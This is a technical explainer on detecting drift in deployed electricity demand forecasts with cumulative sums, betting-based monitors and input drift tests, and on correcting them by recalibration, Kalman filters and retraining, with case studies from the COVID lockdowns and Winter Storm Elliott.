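Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + eₜ − K)

after each day's error eₜ, and raises an alarm when U exceeds a limit H. The allowance K is subtracted every day so that small random errors don't build up. With an allowance of 50 MW, errors of +150, +20, −220 and +300 MW give sums of 100, 70, 0 and 250 MW. The sum can't go below zero, so a long run of good forecasts doesn't build up credit that would hide a later fault.

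The invented operator's errors have a standard deviation of 200 MW, so an allowance of 0.25 standard deviations is 50 MW and a limit of 8 standard deviations is 1,600 MW. While the model is sound, the sum tends to fall by 50 MW a day. After the data centres open, the average error is +100 MW, so the sum tends to rise by 50 MW a day. The average delays below come from run lengths published by the software company SAS, converted to the operator's units. They assume independent, normal errors with a known standard deviation, and a sum that starts at zero.

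| Allowance | Limit | Days between false alarms | Delay for a 50 MW bias | 100 MW bias | 200 MW bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 1,600 MW | 737 | 84 days | 29 days | 11 days |
| 50 MW | 2,000 MW | 2,072 | 125 days | 37 days | 14 days |
| 100 MW | 1,000 MW | 931 | 142 days | 38 days | 10 days |

Raising the limit from 1,600 to 2,000 MW cuts the rate of false alarms by almost two-thirds, but adds eight days to the delay in detecting the data centres. According to Bourazas's university lectures, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best allowance is half the bias the operator wants to catch. The allowance in the third row suits a 200 MW bias, so the alarm catches a bias of that size slightly sooner and smaller ones much later.

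Even if false alarms come 737 days apart on average, a sound model has an almost 40% chance of causing one within a year. The operator would also need a second sum to catch forecasts that are too high, and running both sums would halve the average to 368 days.

False alarms become much more frequent if the errors are correlated. With the lag-one autocorrelation of 0.4 from the earlier two-step-ahead example, they would occur roughly every five months instead of every two years. To compensate, the operator could raise the limit or remove the predictable part of each error before adding it to the sum.

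Machine-learning researchers use nearly the same method under the name Page-Hinkley test. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reports that quality-control engineers usually measure errors from a fixed target, while drift researchers mostly use the average of all observations so far. A fixed target of zero is better for forecast errors, because a running average would gradually move toward the 100 MW bias and make it look normal.

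### Control charts for probabilities

Franck and colleagues adapt the cumulative sum to forecasts of the probability of an event, such as demand exceeding a threshold. Their chart compares the stated probability p with an alternative,

g = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ).

Setting δ = 2 and γ = 1 doubles the odds of the event, so if p is 0.20, the alternative is 0.33. The chart adds ln(0.33/0.20) = 0.51 to the sum if the event happens and ln(0.67/0.80) = −0.18 if it doesn't, and the sum again can't fall below zero. A γ below 1 represents a model whose probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. The operator sets the limit by simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities, so that the chance of a false alarm is the same at every step.

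In simulations, Franck and colleagues designed the charts to average 200 steps between false alarms. With calibrated forecasts, the actual averages were 205 to 234 steps. Forecasts with the wrong odds or the wrong spread set off the alarm after 14 to 43 steps on average. These delays are optimistic because the researchers tuned each chart to the fault they then introduced.

They also tested the chart on a neural network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. They trained and recalibrated the network without any birds or aeroplanes, and the chart raised no alarm over 3,500 images that also contained none. When birds and aeroplanes made up half the images, it raised an alarm on the 33rd image. But only two of the four versions of the chart detected the fault. The other two, tuned to events being rarer than predicted and to probabilities not being extreme enough, missed it.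 An operator who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect needs several charts, and each one adds false alarms.

### Comparing recent data with older data

Drift detectors compare a recent batch of inputs or errors with an older one. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and tries splitting it at different points. If the averages before and after a split differ by more than chance would explain, it reports drift and drops the older part.

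Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (rᵢ − bᵢ) ln(rᵢ / bᵢ),

where rᵢ is the share of recent values in bin i and bᵢ the share of older ones. A common rule raises an alarm above 0.2, whatever the sample size. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n values. That is 0.18 for 50 values and 0.045 for 200. If the invented operator applied the rule to a month of daily temperatures, the average would be about 0.3 without any drift at all.

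In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms on census data with 14 input features by drawing each day's batch from the same data as the reference. Over 30 simulated days, the population stability index (PSI) gave false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 with batches of 100 and on fewer than two with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test averaged less than half a day of false alarms at every batch size. When Singh shifted only people's ages, by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on as many as 90% of the affected days.

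Singh also reports that a stricter threshold, which corrects for testing many features, greatly reduced false alarms. The detailed results don't support this, since the counts are identical with and without the correction. The finding about small batches is more reliable because it agrees with the arithmetic.

### Why input alarms can mislead

A model's average error is

Σ (share of days with condition x) × (average error in condition x),

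summed over all conditions, such as types of weather. Input monitoring measures only the shares. If the model is unbiased in every kind of weather, a hot July changes the shares but leaves the average error at zero. A detector that compares July's temperatures with April's will still raise an alarm, and it will do so every summer.

The data centres have the opposite effect, leaving the shares unchanged while raising the average error by 100 MW in every condition. An input alarm would miss this change, a problem that Solozobov found in card-fraud monitoring. Input alarms are most useful for detecting conditions that are rare or new for the model, such as record cold, because the operator can then act before any error occurs.

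Many systems therefore combine both kinds of monitoring. *DriftGuard* (2026), designed for supply-chain forecasts, runs four detectors, including one for forecast errors and one for inputs, and signals drift if at least three agree. It reports detecting 98% of drifts, with a median delay of five days and a false-positive rate of 3%. If that rate applies to each daily check, there would be about 11 false alarms a year. Requiring three detectors to agree also makes a fault like the one in the data centres example harder to catch, because the input detector won't flag it and the other three must all agree.

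### Betting against the model

Another way to monitor a forecast is to bet against it. A sceptic starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each outcome at odds that would be fair if the model were sound. The payout per unit staked is an e-value, defined as a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the model is sound. The sceptic reinvests everything, so the wealth after t days is the product of the e-values so far:

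Wₜ = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₜ.

For this product to be valid, each day's e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 given everything that has already happened. Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, then states that for a sound model

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

An operator that raises the alarm when the sceptic's wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it monitors and however often it checks. Suppose the sceptic stops betting at 20. In a fair game, no stopping rule can raise expected wealth above the initial 1 unit. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, those cases alone would bring expected wealth above 1.

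The invented operator could bet that its average error is +100 MW instead of zero. The best e-value for a day with error e, in MW, is the probability density of that error with the bias divided by its density without it:

E = exp(e/400 − 1/8).

An error of +150 MW multiplies the wealth by 1.28 and an error of −150 MW by 0.61. Once the data centres are open, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.125 a day on average. Reaching 20 requires growth of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes 3.0/0.125 ≈ 24 days. (The wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it, which adds about two days to the average.)

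In this idealised bet, the errors are independent and normal with a known standard deviation, the sceptic has guessed the size of the bias exactly, and the betting starts on the day the fault does. The last condition matters most because the sceptic tends to lose money while the model is sound. After 100 days without a fault, the typical wealth is about four millionths of a unit. If a fault then began, the sceptic would need about 100 days of winnings to get back to 1.

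The cumulative sum solves this by restoring the sceptic's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The logarithm of the e-value above is (e − 50)/400, which is the daily change in the operator's cumulative sum divided by 400. Keeping the sum at or above zero therefore keeps the wealth at or above 1, and the limit of 1,600 MW corresponds to a wealth of e⁴ ≈ 55. Restoring the wealth breaks Ville's guarantee, so false alarms recur, on average every 737 days. However, a long sound period before the fault no longer lengthens the delay. *E-detectors* (2022) extends this combination of bets and cumulative sums to cases where the operator doesn't know the distribution of the data.

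To keep Ville's guarantee, the sceptic can instead split the initial unit among all possible start dates. Farran's method reserves a share of 1/(t(t + 1)) for a fault that starts on day t. If the data centres open after a year, the share for that day is about 1/134,000, and the ideal bet would raise the alarm after roughly 100 to 120 days instead of 24. According to *E-detectors*, the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

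### What to monitor

Valentin describes a simpler bet on whether each outcome falls inside its prediction interval. After the data centres open, the operator's 90% interval covers 85.8% of outcomes. The ideal bet multiplies the wealth by 0.858/0.9 = 0.953 for each covered outcome and by 0.142/0.1 = 1.42 for each miss. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by 0.0088 a day, so the wealth takes about 340 days to reach 20.

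The table compares this with a bet on the errors themselves and a bet on demand exceeding the top of the interval. The last column gives the approximate delay of a cumulative sum for the same quantity, with a limit that allows one false alarm every 737 days. All figures assume the operator knows the size of the bias.

| Quantity monitored | Ideal bet reaches 20 | Cumulative sum raises alarm |
|---|---|---|
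| Size of each error | 24 days | 29 days |
| Demand above the interval | 69 days | 55 days |
| Misses on either side | 340 days | 150 days |

Here, the choice of what to monitor affects the delay more than the choice of test. Within each column, changing what is monitored changes the delay by a factor of five or more, while the two methods differ by only a few days when both use the size of the error. The two columns aren't directly comparable, though, because false alarms are limited differently in each.

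Even the best test of misses would detect a bias more slowly than a test of errors. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of betting methods, the shortest possible detection delay for a given average time between false alarms is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate of the ideal bet. That rate is 14 times higher for errors than for misses, because recording only whether a forecast hit or missed discards most of the information about a bias.

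The ranking depends on the fault. Suppose the mean error stays at zero but the standard deviation grows from 200 to 300 MW. The interval then covers only 73% of outcomes, and an ideal bet on misses reaches 20 in about 25 days. The cumulative sum of errors would take about 100 days to raise an alarm, which would wrongly suggest that the forecasts were too low. An operator worried about both faults should monitor both the misses and the cumulative sum.

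Betting on misses also requires weaker assumptions. The chance of a miss each day must be 10%, given what has happened so far, but the errors can have any distribution. The bet on the mean error is no longer fair if the standard deviation isn't 200 MW, and Ville's inequality then doesn't limit its false alarms.

### Experiments with betting alarms

PITMonitor, which Farran published in March 2026, detects changes in calibration. It ranks each outcome's PIT value, meaning the outcome's position within the forecast distribution, among all earlier PIT values. If calibration is stable, every rank is equally likely. The method uses past ranks to estimate where new ones will tend to fall, and bets on that pattern. It raises an alarm only if calibration changes, so a model that is equally overconfident throughout never triggers one.

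Farran tested PITMonitor on a neural network that forecasts an artificial data series, giving a normal distribution around each forecast. Each kind of drift had 10,000 test streams, with 2,500 observations before the drift began and 2,500 after. PITMonitor gave a false alarm in 3.8% of streams, within its 5% limit, and detected the drift in the other 96.2%. ADWIN, with its standard settings, gave false alarms in 0.9% and detected the drift in 99.1%. Their average detection delays differed greatly.

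| Drift | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Local, expanding in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

For the expanding drift, the evidence grew slowly until the later steps. A delay of 1,919 observations is 80 days for an hourly forecast and more than five years for a daily one.

ADWIN was better on every measure in this experiment, but its false-alarm rate applies only to 2,500 observations, and it has no limit on the chance of a false alarm over its lifetime. If that rate stayed the same, the chance of a false alarm over 100,000 observations, or 11 years of hourly forecasts, would be about 30%. Many operators would accept that risk for an alarm that comes 17 times sooner. PITMonitor would have a clearer advantage if a model's stated uncertainty became wrong while its errors stayed the same size, but the experiment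 didn't isolate that case.

Other standard detectors did much worse. The Page-Hinkley test gave false alarms in 99.6% of streams. KSWIN, which applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to a sliding window, gave them in about 97%. Farran used the default settings of a popular software library, so these figures are evidence against using untuned defaults, not against the methods themselves. A default alarm limit can be far too low if it isn't adjusted for the errors' standard deviation.

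PITMonitor's guarantee also depends on PIT values being independent and having the same distribution for as long as the model is stable. A demand model whose intervals are too narrow every winter and too wide every summer breaks this assumption without any new fault. A long stable period also makes the method slower to detect a change, and an improvement in calibration can set off the alarm.

Valentin's experiment, published in April 2026, tests a monitor that bets on misses, using a simulated robot that estimates its position from noisy distances to beacons. The robot drifts steadily in one direction, but its software doesn't account for this. At each step, the monitor chooses a random direction, calculates a 90% interval for the robot's position along it and bets that the interval is too narrow. Valentin ran 20 simulations of 500 steps at each of three levels of drift, with the alarm set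 to go off when the monitor's wealth reached 20.

| Drift, relative to baseline | Runs with an alarm | Median step of first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0 of 20 | – |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Double | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

Alarms became more frequent and came sooner as the drift grew, but even at the highest level the monitor missed the fault in 11 of 20 runs. The median times exclude runs without an alarm, so they make the monitor look faster than it was. The monitor raised no alarms at half the baseline drift, but those runs can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate because they contained a real drift that it missed. Valentin nonetheless treats them as a sign that false alarms were under control. Choosing directions at random probably weakened the signal, since many were nearly at right angles to the drift.

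Valentin warns that betting on the wrong alternative can also miss a fault. If the invented operator bets that coverage has fallen to 73% when it has really fallen to 85.8%, the sceptic loses too much on each covered outcome, and the sceptic's typical wealth shrinks. The alarm will probably never go off, despite the fault. Methods that learn how to bet from past outcomes reduce this risk, but they need time to learn.

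### Faults that appear only under some conditions

A sceptic who bets on the overall number of misses can't profit from errors that cancel out. The operator described earlier has intervals that are too wide on mild days, which make up six days in seven, and too narrow on cold days. Suppose that demand exceeds the 95% quantile on 2.5% of mild days and 20% of cold days, which averages exactly 5%. If cold days come at random, a sceptic who doesn't know the temperature has no profitable bet.

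Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, let the sceptic use such information. For a quantile forecast at level τ, the wealth changes each day by a factor of

1 + λ(h − τ),

where h is 1 if the outcome was at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. The sceptic chooses λ before seeing the outcome. With τ = 0.95 and λ = −2, a day below the quantile multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and a day above it by 2.9. A sceptic who makes this bet on cold days and sits out the mild ones would reach 20 after about 23 cold days. Making the same bet every day would gain nothing on average, and the sceptic's typical wealth would shrink.

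Antonov and colleagues prove that an audit with too little information can keep the chance of a false alarm below its cap, yet have no more than that same chance of ever detecting the fault. In their simulations, outcomes fell below the forecast at the right overall rate, but each outcome depended on the one before. A sceptic who ignored the previous outcome usually raised no alarm within 1,460 steps, while one who used it raised an alarm quickly in many of the settings.

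In practice, their method learns λ from features such as price, day of the week or recent sales. They first checked it on 1,000 simulated sales series with correct quantile forecasts, and it gave false alarms in about 5% of them, as intended. They then used it to audit Chronos-2's one-day-ahead forecasts for 1,115 Rossmann shops, with 182 to 549 forecasts per shop. Audits of the overall rate rarely found a fault in the middle quantiles, but those that took account of promotions or Saturdays found faults in many more shops. Chronos-2 had received both as inputs but did not use them well enough.

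An outside auditor may not have that information. For example, a wholesaler that checks a retailer's forecasts may not know when the retailer plans promotions. Adding every available feature isn't always better, because the sceptic then has more to learn before making a profit. Antonov and colleagues found that a single well-chosen feature can reveal a fault sooner than the full set. The invented operator could sensibly start with temperature, because it already knows that its reserves matter most on cold days.

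## Recalibrating and retraining a deployed model

After diagnosing a fault, the operator has to choose a correction. Small corrections need little data and are easy to undo. Larger ones can fix more kinds of fault but can also damage parts of the model that worked. The table orders the options from least to most invasive.

| Correction | Data it needs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the forecasts or rescale the intervals | A few weeks of errors | Forecasts for days that had no bias |
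| Add a small model that predicts the errors | Errors and inputs from many different days | Forecasts that were already accurate |
| Update the parameters after every outcome | An existing model and prompt, clean outcomes | Stability, because the model also follows bad data and temporary changes |
| Retrain on newer data | A long history that includes the new conditions | Behaviour in conditions missing from the newer data |
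| Replace the model | The same history, any new inputs and a long trial | Anything the old model did well |

### Adjusting the output

The simplest correction adds the average of the last n errors to each new forecast. If the bias is b and the daily errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error is

σ² + b² without the correction, and σ² + σ²/n with it.

The correction therefore helps if n is greater than σ²/b². For the invented operator's 100 MW bias, the threshold is 200²/100² = 4 days. With 30 days of errors, the correction cuts the typical error from 224 to 203 MW. If the alarm was false and there was no bias, the correction raises the typical error only from 200 to 203 MW.

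An operator who corrects a forecast's bias only after an alarm will tend to overcorrect slightly, because an alarm is more likely when chance has made the bias look larger than it is. To avoid this, the operator can re-estimate the correction using forecast errors from the days after the alarm. If the prediction intervals are too wide or too narrow, the operator can rescale them instead, as adaptive conformal inference does after every outcome.

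### Correction models with limits

A small correction model predicts the original model's errors from inputs such as the day and temperature, so it can fix a bias that occurs only at weekends, which a constant shift can't. The original model stays unchanged, so the operator can switch the correction off at any time. But correction models can also make forecasts worse, as the neural network described earlier did with volatility forecasts for all five assets. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to prevent this.

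Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Forecast After the Forecast*, apply only a fraction δ of the proposed correction g. If e is the original error, this changes the expected squared error by

−2δ E[eg] + δ² E[g²],

which is an improvement when δ is between 0 and 2E[eg]/E[g²]. Suppose a correction model proposes adding 200 MW every day when the true bias is 100 MW. Applying half of the correction removes the bias exactly. Applying all of it makes the forecasts 100 MW too high, which is as bad as before. If the proposed corrections point the wrong way on average, no positive δ helps.

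Liang and colleagues usually set δ to 0.1 and keep g between −1 and 1, so the version that multiplies the forecast can change a 10,000 MW forecast by at most 1,000 MW. They tested five forecasting models on eight datasets, correcting either the inputs or the output. The error fell in 76 of the 80 cases and rose by at most 3.4% in the other four.

Liang and colleagues also found that some methods for updating deployed models had an unfair advantage in published tests, because they relied to some degree on outcomes that would not yet be known in real use. A forecast for the next 96 hours, for example, can't be fully scored until 96 hours later. When they removed this advantage from one such method, TAFAS, it made forecasts worse than leaving the model alone in 12 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, by 15% in the worst case. TAFAS competes with their own method, so they may have tuned it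 less carefully.

The correction method by Xie and colleagues, CRC, has four safety checks. It uses the neural network's part of a correction only if that part points in the same direction as the remaining error, and it limits the part's size. For each variable and horizon, it then chooses either a linear or a more flexible correction, depending on which did better on validation data (past data not used for fitting). Finally, it returns to the original forecast unless the improvement on the validation data exceeds a set margin.

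On an electricity dataset, forecasts for 95% of the combinations of variable and horizon were no worse after correction with CRC, compared with 70% for an unconstrained neural network. The last of the four checks mattered most, and removing it lowered the figure to 82%. CRC also reduced the mean squared error from 0.198 to 0.173, while the unconstrained network reduced it to 0.181.

Xie and colleagues overstate this as a guarantee against making forecasts worse. In their main results, the mean squared error rose in 16 of 112 cases, by up to 4%. The guarantee assumes that validation data and later data come from the same distribution, which drift violates. The first check also depends on the direction of an error, which is unknown until the outcome arrives. Their proof treats small corrections as harmless in either direction, but a small correction in the wrong direction still increases the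 error.

In *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026) also use a correction that can switch itself off, leaving the original forecast unchanged. Their method issues each forecast before learning from its outcome, so it avoids the unfair advantage that Liang and colleagues identified. It also calculates an upper bound on the error that accounts for drift and dependence between successive outcomes. They report better accuracy and stability across several kinds of forecasting model.

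### Continuous updates with a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter updates a model's parameters after every outcome. In the simplest case, the invented operator uses one to track its bias:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest error − old estimate), with K = P / (P + σ²).

P is the variance of the current bias estimate, so K is large when the operator is unsure of the bias and small when the daily errors are noisy. After each outcome, the operator multiplies P by 1 − K, then adds a constant Q to allow for the bias changing overnight.

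If the operator assumes overnight changes of about 10 MW, then Q = 10² = 100 and K settles at about 0.05. The filter then takes 14 days to absorb half of the data centres' effect. But if the operator knows when the data centres will open, it can add 10,000 to P on that date. This raises K to 0.23, and the filter absorbs half of the effect in three or four days.

### Demand forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns

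The COVID-19 lockdowns severely tested these methods on real power grids. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compared the errors in grid operators' published day-ahead forecasts on randomly chosen days in April 2019 and April 2020. California's forecasts were too high by 1.28% in 2019 and 5.39% in 2020. By then, most Californians had been at home for over a month and the operator had adjusted its forecasts manually. For the invented operator, an error of 5.39% would be 539 MW, far outside its 90% interval.

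Over-forecasting is safer than under-forecasting, but it can leave the grid with too much generation. The lockdown did not increase the average error everywhere. In Germany, forecasts were 3.51% too low on the sampled days of 2019 and 2.49% too high in 2020.

Forecasts of French electricity demand usually have an error of about 1%, but this rose to about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tests whether automatic updates could have done better. Its standard model adds up separate effects, such as those of temperature, time of year and the previous day's demand. A Kalman filter then adjusts the weight of each effect without changing its shape. One version of the filter also sharply increases its uncertainty on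 the first day of lockdown, which it treats as a break.

The table gives the average percentage error of some of their forecasts.

| Forecast | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Standard model, corrected for recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
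| Fine-tuned on lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Adjusted using Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted combination of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter with a break reduced the error by 36% in the first month and 39% afterwards, compared with the standard model corrected for recent errors. Most of its advantage over the ordinary filter came from knowing the date of the change. Its error in the first month was still about twice the normal level. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

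Fine-tuning did almost as well as the filter. It starts from the old coefficients and moves them a limited number of small steps towards values that fit the new data. Almost all the changes were in the coefficients for the previous day's and previous week's demand. During lockdown, every day resembled a Saturday, so the day-to-day changes in demand that the old model had learned no longer held.

The correction borrowed from Italy, which locked down a week before France, helped at first but later made the forecasts worse. On the first two days of the French lockdown, it reduced the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 MW, before the other methods had enough French data to learn from. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the borrowed correction's error was 6.09%, almost twice that of the uncorrected model.

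Forecasts can also stay too low after demand recovers. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) presents forecasts of demand up to a year ahead in 24 European countries. The model estimates the current level of demand and carries it forward. In spring 2020, it carried the lockdown level forward for a year, but demand recovered quickly after restrictions ended, so its forecasts for France and Germany were much too low for most of that year.

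Adding an input that marked the lockdown weeks reduced the model's average error over the whole study by 4% in France and 1% in Germany, but nobody would have known those dates when making the forecasts. In France, a version that didn't track the level at all was still more accurate. A day-ahead model that updates daily would recover much sooner, because its latest data would include the rise in demand. For longer forecasts, the operator has to decide whether a change is temporary and, if so, when to stop correcting for it.

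Frequent updates can also erase what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a neural network updated on months of lockdown data may forecast an ordinary Monday badly. FSNet, which Prabowo and colleagues used for the Melbourne buildings described earlier, is designed to retain older patterns while learning from new data. However, when Liang and colleagues tested it without access to future outcomes, it had larger errors on all eight datasets than iTransformer, a different model that was kept frozen. The two designs differ too much to attribute the gap to updating alone, but the result is a reason to test an updating method in normal conditions as well as during a crisis.

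### Retraining on a schedule

Many organisations retrain whenever new data arrive. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested whether this is necessary, using ten machine-learning models and two retail datasets. One contained daily sales for 28,298 product-store combinations at Walmart, and the other weekly sales of 15,053 products by 46 retailers. The tests covered a year of sales, with retraining intervals from a week to the whole year.

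For most models, accuracy barely depended on how often they were retrained. Even without any retraining, point forecasts were less than 5% worse than with weekly retraining, and quantile forecasts were at most about 6% worse. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75%. Zanotti also calculated the best retraining interval for each sales series and reported the typical values.

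| Dataset | Best interval for point forecasts | Best interval for probabilistic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Walmart sales | 3–4 weeks | about 2 weeks |
| Weekly sales, 46 retailers | 8–10 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The shorter intervals for probabilistic forecasts suggest that stated uncertainty goes out of date faster than the central forecast. An operator that uses quantiles to set its reserve should therefore check them separately from the central forecast when choosing a schedule.

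Retraining less often can also make forecasts more stable. A retrained model can change its forecast for the same future date even if little has happened, and users may then have to revise their plans. In a second study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), Zanotti found that less frequent retraining kept forecasts at least as stable and often made them more so.

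These intervals probably don't carry over to a power grid. Zanotti attributes the results to stable demand in both datasets and notes that demand may not be stable elsewhere. The results are also averages over thousands of products, so a few very bad forecasts would hardly affect them. Such forecasts matter more on a grid than in a shop, because a grid operator that runs out of reserve may have to disconnect customers, not just lose some sales.

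The savings also matter much less to a grid operator, which may have only one demand series to forecast. Zimmermann and Ziel could fit their model to four years of hourly data and produce a year of forecasts in under five seconds. For a model this fast, most of the work of retraining is checking the new version.

### Retraining after an alarm

Scheduled retraining can respond to a small fault sooner than an alarm. If the hypothetical operator retrains every 30 days, a fault will begin on average 15 days before the next retraining, whereas the cumulative sum described earlier takes about 29 days to detect the data centres. However, that alarm gives a false signal only once every 737 days, and the schedule would require about 25 retrainings in that time.

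Retraining so soon may also achieve little. Suppose the operator trains on the latest three years, gives every day equal weight, and has no input that reflects the data centres. After 15 days with the new demand, retraining would raise the forecasts by about 100 × 15/1,095 ≈ 1 MW. The operator could give recent days more weight, but the model would then learn less from older cold snaps. A better long-term solution is a model that includes data-centre demand as an input. Until that model is ready, the operator can add 100 MW to its forecasts.

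*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares updating a model on a schedule with updating it in response to alarms. The model is a classifier that predicts loan defaults, not a time-series forecasting model. The study covers 1.35 million loans, with a test for each year from 2010 to 2018. The scheduled method retrained the model every year on the previous three years of loans. The alarm-based method measured drift in the inputs and checked performance, then recalibrated the model after moderate drift if calibration was poor and retrained it after severe drift.

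In the table, AUC is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen defaulter than for a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Instability is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error. Each retraining costs 5 units and each recalibration costs 1.

| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Instability | Cost |
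|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5% | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6% | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5% | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update after drift | 0.641 | 3.2% | 0.029 | 12 |

Updating after drift improved AUC by about 62% as much as yearly retraining did, at 27% of the cost. It needed one retraining and two recalibrations, which should cost 7 units, so the total of 12 probably includes the initial training. But it removed less than a third as much calibration error as yearly retraining, which would matter to a bank that uses the model's probabilities to set prices or capital.

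The claim that it was also the most stable policy is weak. Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift thresholds after trying 23 policies on the same years they used for the comparison, and the confidence intervals for instability overlap heavily. The timing is also unrealistic, because a loan can take years to default, so a bank wouldn't know all of last year's outcomes when it retrains.

Yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error but made performance less stable than it was without updates. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each new correction partly followed chance patterns in the previous year's data. A correction with fewer parameters might have avoided this.

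### Updates that do harm

A faulty sensor can make an accurate model worse if the model is updated with its readings. Suppose an operator's meter under-reads demand by 300 MW for ten days. The average error over the last 30 days, measured as recorded demand minus forecast, falls by 100 MW, so a correction based on that average lowers the forecasts by 100 MW. The correction looks successful because the recorded errors shrink, but real demand has not changed, so the operator buys too little reserve.

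Methods that react quickly are more vulnerable to faulty data. If a meter failure causes one day's peak to be recorded as 7,000 MW instead of 10,000 MW, the Kalman filter lowers the next forecast by about 150 MW with K = 0.05 and by about 700 MW with K = 0.23. The operator should therefore check that outcomes are plausible before any update and limit how far one outcome can move the model. It should also keep the original data and a record of each update, so that it can redo the updates after repairing a sensor.

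With too little data, the update fits noise. By the formula given earlier for new outcomes, estimating ten coefficients from scratch on 30 days of data raises the expected squared error by about a third, and estimating 28 nearly doubles it. For this reason, Obst and colleagues advised against training a new model on the few weeks of lockdown data. Chen and colleagues instead trained one neural network on several regions at once, with phone-based measures of how much people were travelling as an extra input. In simulations, the network outperformed conventional methods by more than a factor of three.

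A forecast can also distort the data used to retrain the model. Suppose a grid operator forecasts a peak of 10,600 MW and asks customers to cut their use. Demand peaks at 10,300 MW, and the operator retrains the model on that figure. On the next similar day, the model forecasts 10,300 MW, the operator doesn't ask for cuts, and demand reaches 10,600 MW. To avoid this, the operator can record every request and include it as an input, or add the estimated reduction back to the measured demand before retraining.

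This problem is harder for a lender. It never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it has no outcomes to add back for them. The loan data used by Rahman and Tabassum contain only approved loans.

### Testing and withdrawing a new version

Developers should first test a new version on a recent period that they kept out of its training. However, this withholds the latest data, which are the most useful for learning about a change. If the developers later refit the model to all the data, they deploy a version that they haven't tested. The operator can test the refitted version in a parallel run, in which the old and new versions both make forecasts every day but staff act only on the old one.

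A short parallel run can easily favour the wrong version. If the new version has removed the 100 MW bias and is otherwise identical to the old one, it would still have the larger mean squared error about 25% of the time after a week and 9% of the time after 30 days. If the operator requires a statistically significant improvement at the 5% level, the new version has only about a 39% chance of passing after 30 days and would need about 99 days to have an 80% chance.

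It may therefore make more sense to set limits that a sound model will usually stay within. For a 30-day run, the hypothetical operator could require a mean error within 75 MW of zero and no more than six misses of the 90% interval. A sound version would exceed at least one limit at most about 7% of the time. A version with a 100 MW bias would exceed the first limit about 75% of the time. The operator should set the limits before seeing the results. It should also compare the versions on an archive of cold days, since a 30-day run in spring contains none.

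The operator also needs to decide in advance when it would roll back (return to the old version). Keeping the old version running after the switch lets the operator roll back on the same day and check whether the new version is doing better. The old version must keep any correction it still needs. If the operator rolls back to the model from before the data centres opened, it has to add the 100 MW again. The retrained model may already include that demand, in which case adding 100 MW to its forecasts would count the data centres twice.

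The new version also needs its own prediction intervals, because intervals based on the old version's errors may have the wrong width. The 30 errors from the parallel run are enough for a 90% split conformal interval but not a 99% one. For a 99% interval, the operator would have to run the two versions in parallel for longer or use the new version's errors on older data it was not trained on.

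## Electricity demand forecasts in severe winter storms

A severe winter storm can do its damage in two days, while correcting a forecasting model from its own errors usually takes weeks. When Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022, one grid operator's day-ahead forecast of peak demand was 11.6% too low for 23 December, and the worst day-ahead forecasts for 24 December were about 5% too low. These figures come from *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023), a presentation by staff of the US energy regulator (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), as reported in Power Magazine's *FERC, NERC Reveal Disturbing Details from Winter Storm Elliott Inquiry* (2023).

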